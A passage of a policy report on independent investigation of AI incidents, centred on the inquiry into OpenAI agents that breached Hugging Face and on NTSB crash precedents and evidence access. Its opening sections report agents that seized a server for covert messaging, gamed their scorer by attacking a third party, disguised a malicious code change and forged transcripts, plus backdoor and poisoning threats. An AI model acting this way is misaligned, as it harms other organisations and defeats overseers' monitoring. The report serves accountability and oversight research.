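| The investigators missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6 | OpenAI's word, and a single transcript from June 26 | What OpenAI counts as critical |
| June 26 was the first time agents gained administrator access to the package server | OpenAI's word | The true start may be earlier |
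| The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not mean to release | OpenAI's word | Whether its output helped to train released models |

The first row is the best example of a claim that outsiders tested for themselves. On the third visit the search agent found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one with no author. Suppose that the transcripts had really covered only 95 percent of the messages. The chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 would then have been

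0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or less than 4 percent. So if the six likely attributions are right, the claim of well over 95 percent is reasonable. Because many transcripts have short gaps, the investigators put the share of activity actually captured lower, at a bit over 90 percent.

The test depends on the list of messages, which OpenAI extracted on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored the messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last of those days.

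OpenAI's assurance about the period before July 7 matters more. The investigators understood that the company had switched to a fresh server on July 6, erasing the earlier message board. OpenAI reports that when it took the old server offline, it "preserved its storage". If that storage still holds the earlier messages, somebody could check whether anything critical happened in those ten days. By OpenAI's account, agents had administrator control of the server for more than a week of that period and were sharing credentials and results on the board. Whether these count as steps toward the Hugging Face attack depends on when one considers the attack to have begun.

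The investigators also never found out why many of the agents, including all eleven they identified as the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspected that some outside process had killed the agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company's engineers could presumably have found the cause with enough time.

### A locked model and an AI analyst

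The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. In a July 28 update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. The precaution is easy to defend for a system that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would behave differently if given a solvable exercise or told plainly that no scorer would read its transcript. The report's explanations of why the agents acted as they did come from reading what they wrote at the time.

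There was far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and OpenAI eventually let the investigators run 400 million tokens a minute through its models. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large part of the data behind an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. During the breach, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless label. The analysis agent that summarized this episode did not make clear that it was deceptive, and a second one, asked to review the case, made excuses for the behavior.

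The investigators also acknowledge that Sol may have lied to them. They saw no instance of this but were not confident that they would have noticed. This matters less for findings that a particular agent wrote a particular message, because anyone can verify that once the search has located the message, and the known errors in the tracing test were messages the search had missed. Findings that something was absent or rare are much weaker. The investigators concluded that the agents constantly tried to deceive automated checks but rarely tried to deceive humans. This is one of the report's more reassuring results, but it is based on Sol's scans and a limited amount of the investigators' own reading. OpenAI researchers told them that the company's own monitoring systems had found nothing notable so far, but this again relies on the company's word.

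Using a rival developer's model might have reduced the risk of collusion, but the safety filters on commercial models can block investigative work. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze its attack logs with Anthropic's Claude models, but the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own hardware. The three investigators met the same obstacle at OpenAI, and the company removed the filters for them.

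### Three accounts of the same breach

Readers can compare the outside report with the technical timeline Hugging Face published on July 29 and the 37-page report OpenAI published on August 26. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

The accounts mostly agree on the course of the attack. In both the outside report and OpenAI's, agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers shortly after 16:00 UTC on July 11. This agreement is only partly independent, because the investigators took some of the technical detail from the two companies' timelines. The reports differ on small points. Both date the discovery of usable Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on July 10, but OpenAI counted fourteen credentials and the investigators counted two.

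A larger difference concerns motive. OpenAI explains the attack as a search for solutions to the exercises, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* had earlier described agents reading an "answer key". Wijk and colleagues contend that the agents already had the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The timing supports their version, since the agents had found a way to produce answers more than a day before they had working credentials. The evidence on individual agents' motives is less clear. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI classifier marked 97 as interested in the scorer but also marked 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. Still, the motive matters in practice, because a company worried about stolen answers would guard the answers better, whereas agents that attack a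 third party to find out how they will be judged are a problem for any system of oversight.

The two August reports also conflict over falsified records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record, but the investigators thought a grader would probably have used transcripts like theirs. Neither report resolves the point, because neither side had to answer the other.

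Of the three reports, only OpenAI's details what happened inside the company. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic crashed the server on July 4, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders fixed the specific weakness and let the cyber tests resume on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted the company's finding that its training may have reinforced the behavior. In some training runs, agents received rewards after going out of bounds to finish a task,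 and they did so more often as training went on.

These are serious admissions, and a company trying to hide its failures would not have published them. But after the Washington collision, the NTSB found the probable cause in warnings that the FAA had failed to act on. The corresponding questions here are why the staff on call let the run continue and why leaders did not grasp what the message board meant. Only OpenAI has examined these questions, and it answered them in a few sentences. Only OpenAI has examined its claim that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

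Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The outside report omits it too, describing the instructions in general terms as a demand to use only the intended flaw. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's own systems. Hugging Face could show what the intruders did on its servers but had no access to their reasoning. It did not need OpenAI's permission to publish.

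### The case against the inquiry

In a September 9 letter citing The New York Times, Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told OpenAI that it had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only a single week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The agreed period was eighteen days, but nearly all the data the investigators saw came from the last seven, so his description of the data is fair. OpenAI's own timeline shows agents posting on a message board on May 12, then reaching the internet and using other people's credentials on Hugging Face on May 26. The company has no evidence that the May episode is connected with the July attack, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to investigate whether it is.

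The inquiry did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, and evidence of one soon emerged. After the breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company refused to answer, according to a post by Ryan that Fortune (2026) reported. Within two weeks of the outside report, the public learned of the German wiki that other OpenAI agents had been using since May. A footnote in the report mentions that several OpenAI researchers had told the investigators the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but the investigators had no mandate to follow this up.

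Some readers also argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it. They asked for investigations with NTSB-level access and full editorial independence, compulsory once an incident passes a set level of severity. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects trade secrets as a reason to limit access. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she says that "if we can get access to nuclear systems or airplane systems," AI companies can provide it too.

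The strongest version of this complaint probably overstates OpenAI's influence on the findings. Wijk and colleagues contradicted OpenAI on motive and on the altered records, and they listed the weaknesses of their own work at greater length than most critics did. One of them, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach "a major warning shot", which hardly suggests that OpenAI had softened their judgment. A harsher objection is that the investigators should have demanded the earlier transcripts and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused, but withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning.

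The complaint about dependence is harder to answer. The investigators praise OpenAI for openness and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". In another footnote, they explain that METR's work relies on good relations with the companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this concern affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. The disclosure is unusually honest, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had not needed future invitations.

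## Safety boards that have already investigated software and automated driving

Safety boards have legal powers that METR and Redwood Research lacked at OpenAI, and they have been investigating software for about a decade. The NTSB (2021) told the federal car safety regulator that it had investigated four crashes of cars under partial automation between May 2016 and March 2019, three of them fatal. It also investigated a minor crash of an automated shuttle in Las Vegas and the first fatal crash of a self-driving test car.

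### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted by Uber with experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

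| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labeled her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
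| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors worked, but whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

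Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 meters per second squared, and how quickly braking could increase, to 5 meters per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 meters to stop from 44.6 mph, 26 while braking increased to the limit and 16 after that. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds. The software could therefore have stopped the car in time if it had detected the danger slightly more than two seconds before impact, but it detected it with 1.2 seconds left. It was designed to then wait a second in case of a false alarm, and after that to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision.

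Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had recorded some of the same information, and the investigators confirmed that the two sources agreed on the car's movements. The operator told them that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and streaming records that the police obtained showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip.

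Volvo also simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, so the figures are probably optimistic. The board relied on the narrower point that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection.

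The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The organizational findings are more informative than the probable cause, which does not mention the discarded tracking history. Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the video, although its checks up to February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

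Uber did most of what the board wanted before the report came out, because investigators had raised problems with the company as they found them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's braking system on, dropped the one-second wait and kept an object's tracking history when its label changed. It limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 mph. The board's one recommendation to Uber was to finish the safety management system it had begun.

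The state and federal governments responded more slowly. The board asked Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests, and criticized the state for not doing so in the twenty months since the crash. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing and to evaluate them. NHTSA's 2021 order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, which is useful but happens only after a crash.

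### Mountain View, 2018: an uncooperative party

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver must supervise it.

The NTSB made Tesla a party to the investigation, which required Tesla to leave the release of information to the board. Tesla had already published crash data once when the board's chairman warned Elon Musk on April 6, according to the chairman's letter to Musk in the public docket (NTSB, 2018). Musk asked that Tesla remain a party. Around April 10, Tesla issued another statement, which the chairman described as incomplete and speculative about the cause. The board revoked Tesla's party status on April 11.

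Tesla, however, said that it had withdrawn, and that an agreement barring it from releasing information for over a year was "unacceptable", according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). It also called the NTSB an "advisory board" more interested in headlines than in safety and planned to complain to Congress, according to a second Fortune article (2018). Tesla's complaint about delay has some merit, because the board took 23 months to finish. But a manufacturer that can publish selected data during an investigation can settle the public's view of the cause before anyone else has analyzed the evidence.

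Removing a party is a risk for the board when that company understands the recordings best. In its first Autopilot investigation, of a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the board depended on Tesla's proprietary software to turn the recordings into usable figures. After removing Tesla, the board still expected it to answer data requests, and Tesla remained a party to two other investigations, according to a board statement reprinted by Auto Connected Car News (2018). After a fatal 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla supplied still images from all eight of the car's cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

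The Mountain View investigators got their data mainly from a memory card in the car that logged its speed, steering and Autopilot status. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that Autopilot turned the wheel left 5.9 seconds before impact, toward the paved wedge between the highway and an exit lane, and detected no hands on the wheel from then on. At 3.9 seconds it stopped detecting the car in front and began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the 75 mph that the driver had set. The collision warning never sounded, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

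This time the board included the software in the probable cause, along with the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. Its investigators, who had no client, also found that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier. The finding helps Tesla, but neither Tesla nor a plaintiff suing only Tesla would have had much reason to look into the state's repair schedule.

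The board's recommendations had less effect on Tesla than on its competitors. After Williston, the board had asked six carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Tesla was the only one that did not reply. During the Mountain View investigation, it told the board that limits on where a system operates did not apply to Autopilot, because the driver decides where to use it. Tesla had shortened the delay before its hands-off warnings, but the board judged this inadequate and marked Tesla's response unacceptable. The board also asked NHTSA, which unlike the board can force a recall, to examine whether Autopilot was defective. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the driver checks. The board's findings may have contributed to the recall.

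### Ford BlueCruise and Waymo

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es and BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. One car hit a stopped vehicle in San Antonio on February 24, killing its driver. The other hit two stopped vehicles in Philadelphia on March 3, killing both drivers. The board published its findings on March 31, 2026, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*.

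Ford cooperated, and the NTSB made it a party to the San Antonio case along with the city's police. To read the module that monitors the driver's eyes, Ford had to obtain a special tool from the supplier, then extract and decrypt the data itself. The board wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Congress's 2024 extension of the board's powers was meant to address this sort of dependence.

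Some of the evidence was never recorded. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded no data on the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, and the board could not determine the reason. The program that continuously sent Ford data on BlueCruise stopped recording five and a half minutes before impact, although other wireless data showed that the car warned the driver twice in the last half minute. In Philadelphia, the module worked but kept data from only the last two seconds before the crash. No federal rule required Ford to record any of this data.

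Ford had not known about the crashes either. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators called. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on, but a carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla, whose cars send it crash data automatically, filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford filed 35. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. A carmaker that detects more of its crashes therefore appears to have a worse safety record, just as Anthropic looked worse after searching its own transcripts.

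The investigators also tested the product themselves. A photograph from the Philadelphia car showed the driver holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, while the monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road. The investigators had a volunteer sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held in the same place, and the system recorded him as looking through the windshield every time. In San Antonio, a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds had reset the distraction timer, so the system rated the driver as attentive although he looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds.

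The board attributed both crashes to the drivers, who had relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and faced a charge of DUI homicide, according to Newsday, in a case separate from the safety investigation. BlueCruise's failure to detect the stopped car contributed to the San Antonio crash, and Ford's decision to let the system run far above the speed limit, at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

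Two of the six new recommendations went to Ford. In another, the board asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record data on partial automation, which it had first sought in 2017, after Williston. By 2020 the board had marked the regulators' response unacceptable, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. The European Union has required new car models to record the activity of their safety systems since July 2022. The board sent the new recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation in April 2026 (NTSB, 2026). His department had ignored or rejected much of the same advice for nine years.

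Waymo is a newer kind of case because its taxis have no driver who could be at fault. In January 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo had already recalled the software over such behavior the month before. The Austin events were near misses repeated across a fleet that runs the same software, which makes them more like the incidents AI developers report than a single highway crash is.

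### Software failures beyond transport

Two European boards have investigated failures of ordinary software that involved no vehicles. In December 2019, the American company Citrix disclosed a serious flaw in its widely used remote-work software before it had a fix. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by January, and the Dutch government advised organizations to switch off their Citrix servers. The Dutch Safety Board, which can investigate disasters well outside transport, examined the episode as it would an accident and reported in December 2021. Besides the faulty code, it also examined how manufacturers release software and how warnings reach the people at risk. One weakness was that the national cybersecurity center had the authority to warn the central government and vital industries, but not many of the other exposed organizations. The board recommended that the authorities warn every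 potential victim.

Finland's Safety Investigation Authority investigated a data breach that the city of Helsinki discovered in its education division at the end of April 2024. The intruder had obtained data on tens of thousands of pupils and their guardians. The city acknowledged that it had not installed an available fix for the flaw in its remote access server. Accident investigators routinely examine this kind of failure, and would ask who was responsible for the server and who knew it was out of date. They can do this without identifying the intruder, which is the job of the police.

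Neither inquiry involved a system that learns. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would deal with such systems, but they have no cases yet. They would investigate incidents involving authorized self-driving vehicles to understand and reduce risk rather than assign blame. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Where the precedents stop

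The Tempe and Mountain View investigations show that a board can investigate software with learned components and publish findings that the manufacturer dislikes. But the software in those cases did one job, and investigators could judge it by an obvious standard, whether the car stayed on the road without hitting anyone. Uber's system sorted the objects it detected into a few labels and applied written rules to each, so investigators could see in the log which rule had taken effect. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of labels and rules. Investigators could still copy the phone experiment by running the model again with one condition changed, unless the developer has restricted access to it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

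The Tempe investigation was also easier because the car, the road, the witnesses and the victim were all in one city, and American investigators could subpoena the company's records. In the Citrix case, the manufacturer was in the United States and its customers were in many countries. The Dutch board could examine the Dutch response closely, but it could not compel the American company's engineers to testify. A developer's AI agents can use a platform in one country to attack a company in another, and no safety board has yet had to gather the evidence for such a case.

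## Access to logs, model weights and training data

If AI agents attacked a company, the developer would have the agents' transcripts and the model weights, any platform involved would have its own logs, and the company would have only the traces on its servers. An investigation body's conclusions would depend on which of these it could obtain and how much still existed when it asked.

### The kinds of evidence

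Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence left by an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model disappears fastest, because the next request may overwrite it, and the training data lasts longest. The table adapts their ranking to the kinds of evidence an investigation body would want and adds interviews, which they do not cover.

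| Evidence | Who holds it | How soon it disappears | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Developer, deployer, and any company whose systems the agent touched | On each holder's deletion schedule, sometimes within weeks | What the agent did, in what order, and whether its transcript is accurate |
| Transcripts with written reasoning | Developer; deployers often get inputs and outputs but not the full reasoning | At the end of the request, if nobody has arranged to save the text | What the model had in front of it and how it described its task |
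| Exact model version and settings | Developer; customers may see only a version name | When the developer updates or retires the model | Whether a model tested later is the one that misbehaved |
| Surrounding software | Developer, deployer or a contractor | At the next update or rebuild | Whether a safeguard failed, was off or never existed |
| Training data and change records | Developer | Slowly, unless the developer deletes them | Whether training encouraged the behavior, and who approved later changes |
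| Interviews | The staff themselves | As memories fade and people change jobs | What people knew and why they acted as they did |

System logs are the best check on the other records if the agent could not write to them. The transcript forgery that Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI would not have changed the receiving computer's log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and keeping the receiving system's log out of the agent's reach.

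Logs help much less when the fault lies inside the model. If an attacker corrupts training data, the damage may go unnoticed for weeks or months. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that the model produces no log entry recording the tampering, and its outputs shift in ways that are hard to tell from ordinary drift. User complaints also belong in the investigation file. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

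A log might show that an agent called a payment tool at 14:02, but not what text the model had read, why it chose that tool or on whose authority it acted. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, assembles the text the model reads and can save a copy, as Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper on GovAI's website, notes that incident reporting relies largely on public data and so misses agents' written reasoning and browser history. That reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. In the article that carried the AI Now Institute's criticism of the OpenAI inquiry, Wijk describes his own AI analysts as "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

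Investigators often need to know how the surrounding software worked to interpret a transcript. The agents at OpenAI passed messages by creating folders in the cache of a package server, and Wijk and colleagues understood that the server's makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating. Someone who read only the transcripts would see agents exchanging notes but could not tell whether they had bypassed a barrier or whether none existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends keeping records of the permissions in force when each action was taken, the decision to allow it and the origin of every document the agent used. With those records, an investigator can tell whether an agent did something forbidden or had carelessly been given permission to do it.

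Sidhu and colleagues add organizational records to the list, including design changes after release, assumptions about risk and the chain of approval. These records can show that a manager approved a test, but someone usually has to ask the manager why. The NTSB can subpoena a reluctant witness, while an inquiry held at a company's invitation can talk only to staff who are willing and whom the company makes available.

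### One incident at three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigator's access matters more than the type of AI system. Black-box access means only using a model or observing it from outside. Grey-box access adds the logs, instructions and surrounding system, and white-box access adds the weights, the training data and the process that produced them. In practice, access is often incomplete. An investigator who downloads an open model has its weights but may have none of its training data.

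In an invented but plausible example, a regulated financial advisory firm uses another company's model as an assistant. The assistant can search a store of documents, look up its past dealings with customers, and make transactions through a tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorized transaction. The cause might be corrupted examples in the model's fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a job. Or someone might have planted a false document in the store or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. The provider might have updated the model, or the checks on the transaction tool might have been weak.

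The advisory firm has grey-box access. It saves its logs, prompts, document store and tool records, then replays what it can. The suspicious document does not reproduce the behavior on its own, and the policy checks ran as configured. The firm can conclude, with medium confidence, that the document was not the whole cause and that the checks did not malfunction. It cannot rule out that someone configured the checks badly. It also cannot look inside the model, so corrupted fine-tuning and a faulty update remain possible.

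In the paper's fictional incident, the provider has white-box access to the model. Its staff use training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to an output, and trace the steering to corrupted fine-tuning examples. The paper calls this a high-confidence conclusion but warns that such methods are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the answer. Here it finds the fault in its own training set, but a real provider might stop looking once it had a reason to blame the firm's documents.

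The regulator starts with black-box access and whatever the firm hands over. It keeps the outputs and the reported version names, and builds a surrogate model that imitates the original's behavior. This is enough to show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in the material the assistant read. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so even its behavioral findings may concern a different system from the one that gave the advice.

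Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record linking a behavior to the model version, settings and documents that produced it. The EU AI Act does not define such a record. They present their procedure as a starting point that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations. They assigned the confidence levels in their example rather than measuring them.

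Still, the difficulty in the example is real. The most explanatory evidence lasts longest, but the provider holds it, and the party harmed first often has no right to it. According to Legal 500, a customer's contract with an AI vendor may not mention forensic cooperation. Unlike anyone in the example, an investigation body with legal access to the provider's records would have this evidence without sharing the provider's interest in the result.

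### METR's list

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR listed what independent investigators would need. It had already documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Under METR's plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

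| What METR asked for | Level of access | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Black-box is enough, if the developer supplies the right version | Does the behavior recur in similar situations, and could it become worse? |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Grey-box | What did the agents do, did they deceive anyone and did they cooperate? |
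| Interviews with staff | Outside the three levels | Which safeguards were active, and what did people decide? |
| Searches of training data by AI classifiers | White-box | How often did similar behavior occur during training? |
| Retraining without part of the data | White-box, plus computing power | Did that part of the data contribute to the behavior? |

METR considered the retraining experiments, known as ablations, useful for an especially thorough inquiry but not a minimum requirement. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested starting with narrower inquiries to give the public basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, METR's researchers received transcripts and some staff time but could not run the main model or search its training data.

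METR also wants investigators to find out what "motives" drove an agent and how training produced them, which a car crash investigation would not require. Evidence may not settle these questions, but without the training records and the model, nobody can test the developer's explanation.

### When investigators need the weights

"Access to the weights" can mean running the model, examining its internal workings or taking a copy, and these carry very different risks. Investigators can answer many questions by running the model on the developer's premises. They can recreate the conditions of the incident, change one instruction and see whether the behavior continues.

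Rare behavior makes this expensive. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand. The number of runs, n, needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is given by

1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≈ 3,000.

If each run of the model takes hours and uses millions of tokens, investigators depend on the developer's computers even when they have a legal right to the model. A developer could give them access and still make it useless by allowing only fifty runs.

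If investigators suspect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only on a particular input, running the model is not enough because they might never guess the trigger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other tests, such as comparing the weights with an earlier version known to be sound and probing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Investigators can also run these tests on the developer's machines if they are allowed to use their own code. Retraining also requires the weights, usually from a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training.

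The strongest reason for investigators to take a copy of the model weights is that the developer might supply the wrong version, by mistake or otherwise, and might later delete the right one. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, can remove some of the doubt. If the developer records the hash when the incident comes to light, investigators can compute it again before each test and compare the two. They would also have to watch the file load, because a matching hash doesn't show which model is answering over the internet. For most incidents, a verified copy in the developer's building would probably serve as well as one in the investigators' own.

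### Ways to limit theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model almost immediately, whereas someone who steals an aircraft maker's drawings still has to build the aircraft. Developers and governments therefore have good reason to limit the number of copies. The available ways to give investigators access vary in how well they prevent theft, and most give the developer some influence over the investigation.

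Under the most restrictive form of access, outsiders see only documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's judgment of the risks from its models, relying entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers would never see a vetoed review, so one published review is little evidence of how often the veto power matters.

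Working on-site lets investigators examine raw logs, model weights and training data without removing them from the company's premises. But the company controls access to the building and the computers, and it can see which files the investigators open. If it can tell from this which theory they favor, it can prepare its response before they finish.

A restricted interface lets investigators query the model and its records remotely, through software that blocks copying. It is cheaper than sending people and suits repeated tests. But unless the rules forbid it, the developer can log every query, limit the number of runs or leave out awkward records. Investigators also cannot browse the files and find something they did not know to ask for, as the OpenAI investigators did when they noticed forged entries on their third visit.

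Secure computing could, in principle, let investigators test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their tests. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory and produce a signed statement of which program they have loaded. The developer would load its weights onto such a processor, and the investigators would load their tests. Investigators would have to decide most of their tests in advance, trust the chip maker and confirm that the weights are genuine, so the arrangement would suit a well-defined retest better than the opening weeks of an inquiry.

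Embedded evaluators come closest to seeing what employees see. Anthropic's version gives outsiders access comparable to its staff's, including observing training and speaking with employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed such access for METR but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is persuasive for a standing audit of a whole company but less so for an investigation of a single incident, since three researchers found a great deal at OpenAI in six days.

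Embedding evaluators with a developer also creates ties between the two. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

A developer can keep its logs, model weights and training data while investigators choose the tests. The NTSB works this way when it examines equipment at a manufacturer's plant. An AI investigation body would need the same authority over tests, guaranteed computing time, and the right to say publicly what it could not check.

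### Users' privacy and companies' secrets

Transcripts from a widely used chatbot include details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels. Most users will have no connection to the incident, and they never agreed to let a government agency read their conversations. Removing names may not protect them. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies use pseudonyms and aggregation to shield users, but also cite research on attacks that recover identities from such data.

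The privacy objection is weaker for some incidents than for others. Many of the events that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests that involved no customers. When customers are involved, investigators can limit requests to particular accounts and dates, search with software before anyone reads a conversation, and publish paraphrases. Courts already weigh privacy against the need for evidence. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal judge ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

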